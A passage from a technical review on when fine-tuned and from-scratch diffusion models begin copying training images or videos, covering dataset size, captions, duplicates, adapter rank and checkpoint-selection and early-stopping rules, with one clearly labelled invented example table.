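where A_{i,j} is the CLIP similarity to subject j after training on subject i. If a dog scores 78 at its best and 71 at the end, for instance, forgetting is 7. Over six subjects, with 600 steps each at batch size 1, average forgetting was 6.8 for DreamBooth, 6.1 with EWC and 5.2 with LwF. ConceptGuard reduced it to 1.9, but combines a penalty on changes to the adapter with replay of earlier subjects and adjustable embeddings, so the penalty alone may not deserve the credit.

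EWC helped little with the 90 clips either, and the golf-cart prompt still returned something like the last clip. Zanchetta and colleagues got better results by keeping a frozen copy of the model from before each new clip, then training the new model both to learn the clip and to match the frozen copy's predictions. The table gives the results after training on all 90 clips. FVD is the video counterpart of FID, and lower is better for both.

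| Method | FVD | FID | Caption agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 617 | 7.1 | 26.7 |
| EWC | 901 | 6.2 | 28.3 |
| Frozen copy as teacher | 734 | 3.2 | 32.9 |

Plain training has the best FVD even though it generates the wrong clip for the golf-cart prompt, so FVD is a poor test of forgetting. The frozen-copy method also searches its training captions for the one closest to the prompt and starts generation from a noisy version of the matching clip. Some of its apparent recall therefore comes from saved videos, and its scores overstate what the weights have retained.

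## How data, captions and adapter size change the onset of copying

The onset of copying is the training step after which near-exact copies begin to appear among a model's outputs. It depends largely on the number of training images, but captions, repeated images and the choice of weights to train also affect it. The clearest measurements come from small models trained from scratch. Most experiments on fine-tuned models report how much a model copies at the end of a run, not when copying begins.

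### Two timescales in a small face model

Bonnaire and colleagues trained a four-million-parameter network on greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels, using training sets of 128 to 32,768 faces. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images, measured quality with FID and counted copies using a distance-ratio cut-off of 1/3.

Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. The onset of copying was proportional to the number of faces, n:

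τ_gen ≈ 100,000 steps

τ_mem ≈ 300 n steps

With 1,000 training images, copying should begin near step 300,000, which leaves about 200,000 steps in which the model generates good new faces. With 100 images, copying should begin near step 30,000, long before the outputs are good, so there is no safe window. This estimate extends the rule slightly below the smallest training set in the experiment. At about 330 images, copying should begin just as the outputs become good. In one actual run on 1,024 faces, none of the outputs were copies at step 190,000, but 47.2 per cent were by step 1.62 million.

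The figure of 300 steps per image is the total number of training steps divided by the number of images in the training set. Each step used 512 faces, or the whole set if it was smaller, so by the predicted onset a model with a training set of 1,000 faces would have trained on each one about 150,000 times, not 300.

Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the network's width W, the number of channels in its first layers, from 16 to 64. The time to reach good quality and the time until copying began were both inversely proportional to W. Doubling W from 32 to 64 would move good quality up to about step 50,000 and the onset of copying for 1,000 images to about step 150,000. This halves the window between them but leaves the training-set size at which the window disappears about the same. They tested only three widths, so this may not hold for much larger networks.

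A network never copies, however long it trains, if the training set is too large for it to fit every image. After 11 million training steps on 32,768 faces, the loss on unseen faces was still close to the loss on the training faces.

### Why image-specific detail takes longer to learn

The explanation lies in the shape of the exact optimum, the weighted average of training images given in the opening section. Consider two training images a distance D apart, and a noisy mixture that moves from one towards the other. At low noise, where α_t is close to 1, the second image's weight rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a distance of about

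4.4 σ_t² / D

For D = 1, this distance is 1.1 at σ_t = 0.5 but 0.044 at σ_t = 0.1. At low noise, the optimal estimate therefore switches abruptly from one training image to the other. Neural networks tend to learn gradual changes before abrupt ones, a tendency called spectral bias. The network first learns a smooth function that depends little on which faces are in the training set. It fits the abrupt switches much later, and then begins to copy training images.

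Bonnaire and colleagues support this account with a simplified two-layer network in which the first layer stays random and only the second trains. Its training equations have an exact solution. The remaining error in each independent component of the solution shrinks as

exp(−c λ τ)

Here τ is training time, c is a constant and λ is an eigenvalue, which sets how fast a component is learned. A component whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to learn. When the network has many more parameters than the number of training examples, n, the relevant eigenvalues fall into two groups. The large ones do not depend on n, and their components capture the overall distribution of the data. The small ones correspond to details of individual examples and shrink roughly as 1/n, so the time needed to learn these details grows roughly in proportion to n. This calculation uses random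 data drawn from a bell curve, so it shows how the two timescales can arise but does not prove that faces behave the same way.

### Repetition and batch size

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later on larger training sets even when models train on each image equally often. At a fixed batch size, doubling the training set halves how often the model trains on each image, which might delay copying by itself. To remove this difference, they trained on sets of 128 to 512 faces and used the whole set at every step. The onset was still proportional to the training set size n, so a model training on 512 faces could use each face about four times as often before copying as one training on 128.

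Repetition still matters. Marion and Wu trained models on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images at batch sizes from 16 to 128. The onset of copying was proportional to the number of images and inversely proportional to the batch size, as expected if copying began after a fixed number of views per image.

These results are hard to reconcile. In the whole-set experiment, the batch grew with the training set, but this did not cancel the delay. The optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, probably doesn't explain the difference, because Marion and Wu used Adam, and Bonnaire and colleagues obtained the same proportional delay with Adam on synthetic data. Perhaps a larger batch speeds up copying only until the average over the batch is accurate enough, after which extra images add little. For now, comparing two runs requires the number of steps, the batch size and the number of images.

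### Other data and larger models

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also reports that the onset of copying comes later in proportion to the size of the training set, both for image models and for MD4, a diffusion model that generates text by filling in masked words. After the onset, MD4 began to produce exact or nearly exact copies of its training text.

Marion and Wu compared networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters. Larger networks began to copy sooner, but their best images before the onset were also better. Raising the learning rate also improved those images and made the onset earlier, though less than proportionally. Marion and Wu date the onset to when the loss on unseen images separates from the training loss. This happens before the first copies appear, so their step counts are not directly comparable with counts based on copied outputs.

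A network's width and depth affect copying differently. Gu and colleagues measured the largest CIFAR-10 training set for which at least 90 per cent of outputs were copies. Making the network 2.5 times as wide raised this limit from about 1,000 images to about 5,000, while making it deeper first raised the limit and then lowered it. Reducing the images from 32 pixels a side to 8 raised the limit from about 1,000 to about 8,000.

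Whether a model has time to learn before it copies also depends on what it has to learn. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained diffusion models on six-by-six grids of black and white squares. Each grid was divided into groups, and every group had to contain an even number of black squares. This made it possible to check exactly whether an output obeyed the rule and whether it was in the training set. For their medium-sized network, at batch size 256, the onset followed

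τ_mem ≈ 35 N^1.14

where N is the number of training grids. This gives about 460,000 steps for 4,096 grids, and doubling the set multiplies the time by 2.2. Larger networks copied sooner, while the smallest hardly copied at all within a million steps.

The rule's difficulty had little effect on when copying began, but it greatly changed how long the model took to learn the rule. Learning took about 1,000 steps for groups of two squares, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. With groups of six, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 grids began to copy before they had learned the rule, while models trained on about 4,000 or more learned it first. Even the new, valid grids consisted mostly of groups copied from different training examples, which a test for whole copies would miss.

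### What carries over to fine-tuning

All of these models started from random weights, so their step counts are not a sound basis for planning a fine-tuning run. A base model can already generate good images, so fine-tuning has no direct equivalent of the 100,000 steps needed to reach good quality. The closest equivalent is the time needed to learn the new subject or style. The step counts also depend on the optimiser. In the synthetic test by Bonnaire and colleagues, good quality and copying both came after far fewer steps with Adam than with the simpler method used for the faces.

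The 2026 tests by Marion and Wu and by Wang and colleagues confirm that larger training sets delay copying, but they do not test fine-tuning. The fine-tuning experiments below also support a delay, but they do not establish that the onset of copying is proportional to the number of images.

A fine-tuned model can also copy incidental details before it has learned its subject. In one example from *T-LoRA*, a rank-64 adapter was trained on a single photograph of a cat. At training step 200, it still drew the cat incorrectly but added a flower from the photograph to a new picture. Similarly, with the difficult grid rules, the model began copying before it learned what its user wanted.

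### Number of images in fine-tuned Stable Diffusion

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on subsets of Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten classes, such as churches, golf balls and parachutes. They captioned every image "a picture" in one version and added the class name in the other. Each run trained on 400,000 images, counting repeats, in about 6,250 updates of 64 images each. The researchers then generated 10,000 images with the training captions.

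| Training images | Views of each image | Copies with "a picture" | Copies with the class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 21.95% | 46.89% |
| 500 | 800 | 20.63% | 38.79% |
| 800 | 500 | 7.30% | 20.46% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 2.85% | 10.67% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.06% | 0.21% |

These results are for full fine-tuning of the denoising network. Copying nearly disappeared at 2,000 images, but the model had also seen each image only a fifth as often as in the 400-image run. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of set size from that of repetition.

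Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, trained from scratch, help to separate the effect of dataset size from that of repetition, because all the models saw each of their training images the same number of times. Among models trained without labels, 92 per cent of outputs were copies with 1,000 training images, 61 per cent with 2,000 and 9 per cent with 5,000. The models with smaller datasets copied more even though they trained for fewer steps.

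Fine-tuning on more than 2,000 images can still produce copying. To test a remedy, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) deliberately induced copying by fine-tuning for 500 passes on 2,500 photographs, each with its own descriptive caption. That gave each image two and a half times as many views as in the 2,000-image run above.

Fine-tuning can increase copying even with larger training sets. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 captioned web images from LAION for 100,000 steps at batch size 16, or about 160 views per image. They measured copying by the 95th percentile of SSCD scores across 4,000 outputs. This score was much higher than the base model's, so fine-tuning had caused the increase. It was also higher than the score from comparing the training set with itself.

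### Captions

Captions that named the class made copying roughly two to four times as common in experiments by Gu and colleagues. The class names in effect divide a set of 400 photographs into about ten smaller sets, each with its own caption and easier to copy.

Labels can increase copying even when they don't describe the images. Gu and colleagues assigned labels at random to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. About 10 per cent of outputs were copies when every image had the same label, but over 90 per cent were copies when there were 1,000 different labels. When they gave each of the full 50,000 images its own label, over 65 per cent of outputs were copies, compared with none from an otherwise similar model without labels.

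Somepalli and colleagues tested captions on Imagenette by fine-tuning separate models with four kinds:

- the same words for every image;
- the name of the class;
- a description of each image written by BLIP, an automatic captioning model;
- six random tokens (words or parts of words) for each image.

Copying was lowest with the shared caption and highest with the descriptions. Random captions also identify individual images, so the fact that they led to less copying than descriptions seems to contradict the results with random labels. A likely explanation is that a label has its own trainable vector, while a random caption passes through a text encoder that never learned to distinguish such strings. When Somepalli and colleagues also trained the text encoder, copying increased for all four kinds of caption, especially the descriptions and random tokens.

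Avoiding descriptive captions led to a worse FID, where lower is better. The model trained on descriptions scored 17.7, while the other three scored between 39.8 and 47.4. That advantage may come partly from the copying itself.

Both studies generated images with the captions used in training. The results show how easily someone who knows or guesses a caption can recover its image, but not how often other prompts produce copies. A photographer who captions every picture in detail should test those exact captions as well as the prompts customers are likely to use.

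### Duplicate images

Repeating an image usually increases copying, but the effect depends heavily on whether its caption is repeated too. Somepalli and colleagues made some images more likely to be sampled during training. On Imagenette, more duplication led to more copying. On the 10,000 LAION images, copying rose until the chosen images were ten times as likely to be sampled as the others, then fell for reasons they do not explain.

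They then generated 20 captions for each image with BLIP and used different ones for the repeats. When images appeared five times as often as normal, this led to much less copying than repeating each image with one caption. With varied captions, copying decreased as duplication increased, though FID became moderately worse at high levels of duplication. Longer training increased copying with either method, but more slowly when the captions varied.

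The pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows a similar pattern. Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-duplicates among eight million LAION images. The model copied images from some of these groups, but only those whose captions were also similar. Version 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, copied almost none of them.

Removing duplicates did not eliminate copying, however. Somepalli and colleagues ran 100,000 real user prompts through version 2.1 and compared the outputs with about 400 million training images. About 1.2 per cent of the outputs scored above 0.5 on SSCD. Some of these were false matches between pictures with simple textures, but the search covered only about 40 per cent of the training data, so it could have missed real copies.

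Researchers also use duplication to create models that copy known images. *Broken Memories*, for example, reuses a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on 200 images repeated 200 times each and 120,000 images that appeared once. The repeated images made up a quarter of the training examples. A burst of almost identical portraits in a personal collection is likely to have much the same effect, especially if every portrait has the same caption.

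### Adapter rank

In the Imagenette experiments by Gu and colleagues, models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters copied far less than fully fine-tuned models after about 800 passes over 500 training images.

| What trained | Copies with "a picture" | Copies with the class name |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 0.20% | 2.07% |
| Whole denoising network | 20.63% | 38.79% |

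None of the adapters trained on 1,000 or more images produced copies. Their learning rate was three times that of the full network, so a lower learning rate cannot explain the difference.

Low rank still does not prevent copying on very small sets. Guo and colleagues' rank-1 adapter reproduced its photograph reasonably well, but it had to store only one image and trained on it 64,000 times. The adapters in the table had to fit 500 images and trained on each far fewer times. In the single-image examples from *T-LoRA*, adapters at ranks 4, 16 and 64 all tended to overfit before they had fully learned the subject. A rank low enough to prevent copying from a product catalogue may therefore still allow it when the training set is a single portrait.

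Comparisons between ranks also depend on the other training settings. *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps those settings the same at every rank, because tuning each rank separately would mix the effects of rank and tuning. The results therefore describe one training budget, not the best that each rank can achieve. The study uses FID, which measures image quality, not copying. Gu and colleagues also used one learning rate for all ranks, and their low-rank adapters might have copied more in longer runs.

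### Choosing which weights to train

Other factors matter besides the number of trained weights. In *MemControl*, Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 110,000 chest X-rays with text from the accompanying medical reports. A copied X-ray could help someone identify the patient. Removing near-duplicates is also impractical for such data, because X-rays of different people look similar.

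They compared full fine-tuning with three ways of training fewer weights. Attention tuning trains only the attention layers. SV-DIFF adjusts the strengths of fixed components within each weight matrix, and DiffFit trains mainly small offsets and scaling factors. MemControl searches for the best places to apply such changes. It writes the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ_0 + ω ⊙ Δφ

where θ_0 is the base model, Δφ is the change learned in training and ω is a list of zeros and ones that switches parts of the change off or on. The search works as follows:

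1. Choose a pattern of zeros and ones.
2. Fine-tune the model on 1 per cent of the data plus 100 image-caption pairs repeated 50 times each.
3. Measure how strongly the captions of the repeated pairs affect the model's predictions, as a sign of memorisation, and measure image quality with FID.
4. Use these scores to choose new patterns, and keep every pattern that no other pattern beats on both measures.

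Dutt and colleagues then picked the pattern with the lowest average of the two scores and trained it on the full dataset. They counted copies using Carlini and colleagues' search for groups of nearly identical outputs.

| What trained | X-rays extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0 | 323.8 |
| Whole denoising network | 356 | 35.8 |
| Attention layers | 358 | 40.3 |
| DiffFit | 69 | 15.2 |
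| SV-DIFF | 63 | 12.8 |
| MemControl's selection | 28 | 11.9 |

The selected pattern trained only 0.019 per cent of the network's parameters. The better FID suggests that the model learned to generate X-rays and did not avoid copying simply by learning too little. Adding a second remedy, which detects memorisation during training from the strength of the caption's effect, reduced the number of extracted images to 16.

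Attention tuning copied as much as full fine-tuning, so freezing most layers is not enough to reduce copying. Searching for the best subset of attention layers helped only a little, and 281 images were still extracted. MemControl's selection also covered most of the attention layers, including all those that process the caption, but because it used SV-DIFF, it could change only a few numbers in each. The limit on how much each layer could change seems to have mattered more than the number of layers tuned.

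Dutt and colleagues reused the same pattern on Imagenette to test it on ordinary photographs. The count of copied images was 108 with MemControl and 226 with full fine-tuning, but it was already 105 for the base model before any fine-tuning on this set. Some of these matches may be false alarms or images from the original training, so the increase over the base model is more informative than the total. It was 3 for MemControl and 121 for full fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but it is one transfer test, and finding a new pattern requires many short training runs.

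For video, one option is to train only the temporal layers, which connect one frame to the next, and leave the layers that draw the individual frames unchanged. Rahman and colleagues did this with ModelScope and clips from UCF-101. They found no copied content even when they used about 100 clips of a single kind of action. In a comparison of training methods, the average of the highest VSSCD scores was:

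| Training method | VSSCD score |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.47 |
| LoRA | 0.37 |
| Temporal layers only | 0.30 |

Training on so few clips would otherwise be a serious risk. Another video model, which Rahman and colleagues trained from scratch, scored 0.95 with 100 clips and still 0.83 with 1,000.

These scores suggest little copying of pictures, but they don't rule out copied movement. VSSCD compares the appearance of frames, while temporal layers mainly learn motion. A model could reproduce a person's distinctive walk with a different body and background and still have a low score. Anyone using this method should therefore also check the optical flow and the highest score for any single frame.

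### Settings and evidence

| Change in setting | Effect on copying | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later onset, fewer copies | Strong from scratch; moderate in fine-tuning, where views per image also fell |
| Larger batch | Earlier onset in one study | Mixed; from scratch only |
| Wider network | Earlier onset | Strong from scratch; greater depth has no consistent effect |
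| More distinctive captions | More copies when prompts repeat them | Strong; two fine-tuning studies agree, though random captions are less clear |
| Training the text encoder too | More copies | Limited; one fine-tuning study |
| Repeating images with the same caption | Usually more copies | Moderate; controlled fine-tuning and a similar pattern in a pretrained model |
| Varying the captions of repeated images | Fewer copies than with one caption | Moderate; one fine-tuning study on two datasets |
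| Higher LoRA rank | More copies | Limited; one fine-tuning study with fixed settings |
| Restricting how much each layer can change | Fewer copies | Moderate for X-rays; one transfer test on photographs |
| Training only a video model's temporal layers | Less copied appearance; effect on motion unknown | Limited; one study |

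## How to decide when to stop training

Larger training sets, plainer captions and smaller adapters all tend to postpone copying, but when to stop still depends on what the model is for. A step count from someone else's run is a poor guide because it does not show how often the model trained on each image.

### Exposures per image

Take a DreamBooth run of 1,000 steps at batch size 1 on five photographs. The model trains on each photograph 200 times. The test in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* used 500 passes over 2,500 images, or 500 exposures of each. At a batch size of 16, for example, that would take about 78,000 steps. It would be 78 times as long as the DreamBooth run in steps, but only 2.5 times as long in exposures:

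exposures per image = steps × batch size / number of images

*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to count how many noisy versions of each image a model trains on. For Ho and colleagues' original recipe on CIFAR-10, the count is about 2,000.

The batch size is the total number of images per update. If two graphics cards each process four images, and the software accumulates three rounds before updating the weights, the batch size is 24. When some images come up more often than others, the formula for the exposures of image i becomes steps × batch size × p_i, where p_i is the chance of drawing that image. Near-duplicates count together, so five frames from one burst, with 200 exposures each, amount to almost 1,000 exposures of a single picture.

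| Run | Steps | Batch size | Images or clips | Exposures of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth on five photographs | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 200 |
| Stable Diffusion on Imagenette (Gu and colleagues) | 6,250 | 64 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Wan on one clip (Guo and colleagues) | 700 | 32 | 1 | 22,400 |
| Eight vectors on one picture (Saglietti and colleagues) | 5,000 | 8 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Small face model at its predicted onset of copying (Bonnaire and colleagues) | 300,000 | 512 | 1,000 | 153,600 |

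No single limit on exposures suits every model. The Imagenette model was copying after 400 exposures, while the face model should start only after about 150,000. These runs differ in the base model, the captions and which weights were trained, and the size of the training set also has a separate effect.

The optimiser can matter as much. In *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2026) trained small models on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, giving each the same starting weights, image order and noise. After 60,000 steps, copies made up 1.3 per cent of outputs with SGD, a simple optimiser, 2.5 per cent with the widely used AdamW, and 16.1 per cent with Muon, which is newer and faster.

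The learning rate has a less predictable effect. Copying began sooner at higher rates in Marion and Wu's experiments, but they also review work in which large learning rates prevented memorisation. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only in minima whose sharpness is at most proportional to 1/η, and fitting every training image exactly may require a sharper minimum than a large η allows.

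Counting exposures per image is most useful for adjusting a run that already works. If the batch size doubles and nothing else changes, half as many steps is a sensible first guess. If the training set grows from five photographs to ten, doubling the steps keeps the number of exposures per photograph constant.

### Saving and comparing checkpoints

A model can learn a picture's content in a hundred steps and take thousands more to learn its surface detail. Checkpoints at equal intervals would therefore be too sparse early in training or needlessly dense later. Doubling the interval works better. Nine checkpoints, at steps 25, 50, 100 and so on, reach step 6,400. The procedure is:

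1. Before training, hold back at least one picture. Choose training captions, partly related prompts and unrelated prompts. Fix at least 20 seeds, the guidance setting and the sampler.
2. Generate the full set of test images with the base model.
3. Train, save checkpoints at doubling intervals and generate the same set from each one.
4. For each checkpoint, record the highest SSCD score for every training image, the spread between seeds, and how well the model follows unrelated prompts compared with the base model.
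5. Plot these curves together against the step number on a logarithmic axis, and look at the pictures too. Noise can increase the spread and lower the SSCD scores, so a corrupted checkpoint may look safe on the plot.
6. Choose a checkpoint for the intended purpose, then test it with new seeds.

If copying begins between steps 1,600 and 3,200, training can resume from the step-1,600 checkpoint with more frequent saves. Resuming requires that checkpoint to include the optimiser's state as well as the weights.

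### One run, three purposes

Suppose an illustrator fine-tunes an adapter on 20 drawings of a cartoon fox, each with its own caption, at batch size 4. **All the numbers in this table are invented.** The second column shows the share of outputs that people accept as the illustrator's style, and the third shows the share they accept as the right fox. A drawing counts as recovered if its own caption produces an output with an SSCD score above 0.7. The last two columns are relative to the base model.

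| Steps (exposures) | Right style | Right fox | Highest SSCD score | Drawings recovered | Spread between seeds | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (10) | 35% | 10% | 0.31 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 100 (20) | 70% | 35% | 0.36 | 0 | 95% | 99% |
| 200 (40) | 88% | 62% | 0.44 | 0 | 90% | 98% |
| 400 (80) | 91% | 86% | 0.58 | 0 | 78% | 96% |
| 800 (160) | 92% | 93% | 0.74 | 2 | 55% | 91% |
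| 1,600 (320) | 92% | 94% | 0.88 | 11 | 30% | 84% |
| 3,200 (640) | 93% | 95% | 0.95 | 19 | 12% | 73% |
| 6,400 (1,280) | 93% | 95% | 0.97 | 20 | 5% | 58% |

For **faithful storage**, the best checkpoint is step 6,400. The illustrator wants to recover every drawing with any seed, and only this last checkpoint returns all 20. It follows unrelated prompts badly, but that doesn't matter if the illustrator attaches the adapter only to retrieve a drawing. SSCD is not sensitive to small changes, so pixel error is a better measure of whether the lines are accurate enough or the model needs more training.

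Step 400 is a good place to stop for putting the same fox in new scenes. At that checkpoint, the model draws the fox correctly in 86 per cent of outputs and has not yet reproduced any of the original drawings. Accuracy is seven percentage points higher at step 800, but two of the original drawings reappear and the outputs vary much less.

Stopping at step 200 suits a publisher who wants new pictures in the illustrator's style, must avoid copies, and does not need the model to draw a particular fox correctly. At that step, 88 per cent of outputs have the style and the highest SSCD score is 0.44. Training to step 400 would add only three percentage points to the share with the style and raise the highest SSCD score to 0.58, which is high enough to suggest partial copies.

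It helps to write down the limits before looking at the results, because it is tempting to relax them for an attractive checkpoint. Sometimes no checkpoint meets the limits, and the user has to change the data or the training method. For example, the cat adapter in *T-LoRA* copied a flower before it could draw the cat, so stopping earlier or later could not have fixed the problem.

### Testing the choice on new seeds

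The checkpoint with the fewest copies may simply have been lucky with the test seeds. Even a clean result on new seeds leaves some doubt. If none of N independent outputs is a copy, the true copying rate could still be as high as

U = 1 − a^(1/N)

where a is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher than this limit. For 200 clean outputs and a = 0.05, U is 1.5 per cent. To compare all eight checkpoints in the table on equal terms, a has to be 0.05/8, and U rises to 2.5 per cent.

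Wang, Wang and Cai base a selection rule on the same statistics. They first fix a list of up to 100 candidate checkpoints and generate 5,000 new outputs from each. They then calculate an upper bound on each checkpoint's copying rate, discard checkpoints whose bound exceeds a chosen threshold, and select the remaining one with the best FID from earlier tests. Finally, they evaluate the selected checkpoint on another batch of new outputs, without changing the selection.

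They compared the corrected rule with a shortcut, which was to take the best checkpoint whose observed copying rate was within the budget. With a budget of 5 per cent, the shortcut exceeded the budget in 459 of 500 trials, while the corrected rule did so once. The shortcut's copying rate averaged 5.15 per cent, only slightly too high, because it tended to pick a checkpoint right at the limit. With a budget of 10 per cent, the shortcut exceeded the budget in only 6 trials.

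The corrected rule needed 500,000 outputs per decision, which is too many for most people who fine-tune a model. Another rule used 5,000 outputs to test a single checkpoint, chosen to be well below the limit. It never exceeded the 5 per cent budget, but it approved no checkpoint in 37 of the 500 trials, and its average FID was worse (77.9 against 75.6). All these guarantees cover only the copies that the chosen detector can find and the prompts used in the test.

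### Training loss

The training loss that software usually displays hardly shows when a model has learned its subject. In *Is This Loss Informative?*, Voronov, Khoroshikh and colleagues (2023) tracked the loss while personalising Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 48 subjects. Similarity to the training images rose sharply and then levelled off, while the loss fluctuated with no visible trend. For textual inversion, even a batch size of 128, 64 times the default, did not help.

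The training loss shows no clear trend mainly because the noise level is chosen at random, and the loss differs far more between noise levels than it changes as the model learns. Voronov and colleagues therefore picked eight training inputs at the start and fixed their captions, noise levels and noise patterns. They kept training on random inputs, but after every step they also computed the loss on the fixed ones. This second loss levelled off at about the same time as the similarity score.

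Their stopping rule, DVAR, compares how much the fixed-input loss has varied recently with how much it has varied since the start:

variance of the last N losses / variance of all losses < α

The DVAR experiments on DreamBooth with LoRA used N = 440 and α = 0.4. The table compares the default number of training steps with the average number at which DVAR stopped. Likeness is the CLIP similarity between generated images and the training images, and caption agreement is measured on new prompts.

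| Method | Steps | Likeness | Caption agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 6,100 → 566 | 0.840 → 0.795 | 0.209 → 0.227 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 1,000 → 665 | 0.865 → 0.784 | 0.203 → 0.238 |
| Custom Diffusion | 500 → 348 | 0.755 → 0.742 | 0.258 → 0.259 |

Human raters found DVAR's images for new prompts at least as good as those from the full run in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons. When they judged likeness, the figure was 42 per cent for textual inversion and 68 to 70 per cent for the other two methods. With DreamBooth, DVAR had a likeness score of 0.784, while a fixed run of only 367 steps scored 0.855. DVAR trained for nearly twice as many steps, so the number of steps alone cannot explain its lower score.

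DVAR detects when the model stops improving on its training images, but does not measure copying. It could end a run meant to store images far too soon, while surface detail is still improving slowly. For a style model, it could stop too late, because copying does not raise the loss on training images.

### Loss on held-out images

The loss on images held out of training gives a better warning of copying. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained models with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The losses on training and held-out images fell together at first and then separated, and the models began to copy. After 262,144 steps, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1 per cent with the largest training set to 100 per cent with smaller ones. When the researchers stopped the run on 16,384 images as the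 losses separated, the FID was 5.4 and the copying rate was zero. They found the same overfitting when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on part of LAION.

Early stopping also makes large networks safer to use. Urfin and colleagues trained networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small sets of faces. Large networks trained for very long approached the exact optimum and copied training images. When stopped early, they reached a lower held-out loss and a better FID than smaller networks. In Bonnaire and colleagues' small face model, held-out loss began to rise some time before copies appeared, which is another reason for confidence in early stopping.

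### Biased generalisation

Many people stop training when the held-out loss reaches its minimum. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues found in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) that outputs already lean towards the training images by then. They had described this a year earlier, using artificial data, in a workshop abstract, *Early-stopping Too Late?*.

In the later experiments, they trained 15 models on different sets of 1,024 small greyscale faces and used each model to generate images from the same noise. At first, the models' outputs became more alike, which suggests they were learning what faces have in common. The outputs then became less alike while the held-out loss was still falling. Near the minimum of that loss, some outputs had features very similar to those of the nearest training face but did not reproduce it. On average, fewer than one output in 1,000 counted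 as a copy under the usual distance-ratio test at any checkpoint.

Artificial sequences with known statistics helped to explain how this can happen. Let x_0 be the clean sequence, x̂ the best possible estimate from its noisy version and x̂_θ the model's estimate. The loss on one example splits into two terms:

ℓ = −x̂ · log x̂_θ − (x_0 − x̂) · log x̂_θ

The first term measures how far the model is from the best estimate. In the second, x_0 − x̂ is the part of x_0 that can't be predicted from the noisy version. For unseen data this part averages to zero, so the second term does not affect the held-out loss. But during training, the model is trained repeatedly on the same values of x_0 and can lower the second term by shifting its predictions towards them. The held-out loss keeps falling as long as the first term shrinks.

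Garnier-Brun and colleagues also added noise to sequences and had the model restore them. At an early checkpoint, the model restored training and unseen sequences equally well, but at the minimum of the held-out loss it restored training sequences better. This phase was longer with 5,000 training sequences than with 12,000, and negligible with 70,000.

These results seem to conflict with those of Favero and colleagues, who also trained two models on separate sets of faces and found nearly identical outputs until copying began. The two groups use different reference points, which may explain much of the disagreement. Favero and colleagues place the start of copying at the point where the training and held-out losses separate, which can happen while the held-out loss is still falling. Stopping when the losses separate should therefore be safer than waiting for the held-out loss to reach its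 minimum.

With few images, the two losses may differ from the start because some pictures are harder to denoise than others. It makes sense to subtract this initial difference:

gap at step τ = [L_held(τ) − L_train(τ)] − [L_held(0) − L_train(0)]

Both losses should use the same fixed noise levels and patterns, as in DVAR. Neither group has tested this rule on fine-tuned models. For a model of one dog, the held-out picture should show the same dog, or the gap between the losses may open as soon as the model starts to learn the dog.

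How much the bias matters depends on the use. Outputs that lean slightly towards the training images may be harmless in a model trained on photos of someone's dog, but not in one trained on medical scans. The experiments cover small models trained from scratch, without captions or guidance. Garnier-Brun and colleagues suspect that guidance could strengthen the bias but did not test it.

### When a shorter run is not enough

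In *InstructionCrafter*, Okamoto, Iizuka and Fukui (2026) fine-tuned the video model VideoCrafter2 to illustrate written instructions step by step. Their 578,000 training sequences came from web videos, many with blur, noise or subtitles. After full fine-tuning, the model reproduced these defects, so they tried shorter runs. A vision-language model scored how well the pictures followed the instructions and how natural and free of defects they looked.

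| Training at batch size 32 | Exposures per sequence | Following instructions | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, 10,000 steps | 0.6 | 0.514 | 0.653 |
| All layers, 50,000 steps | 2.8 | 0.553 | 0.598 |
| All layers, 100,000 steps | 5.5 | 0.568 | 0.662 |
| Spatial layers frozen, two small adapters added, about 100,000 steps | 5.5 | 0.569 | 0.742 |

The shortest run followed instructions less well than the longest and looked no better. The model saw each sequence an average of 0.6 times, so repeated training on individual sequences cannot be the cause. But the defects recur across the collection. If one sequence in ten had subtitles, the model would have trained on 32,000 subtitled sequences by step 10,000. Freezing the spatial layers, which draw the frames, worked better than stopping early, and the new adapters improved quality further. The dip at 50,000 steps suggests that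 small differences in these scores are unreliable.

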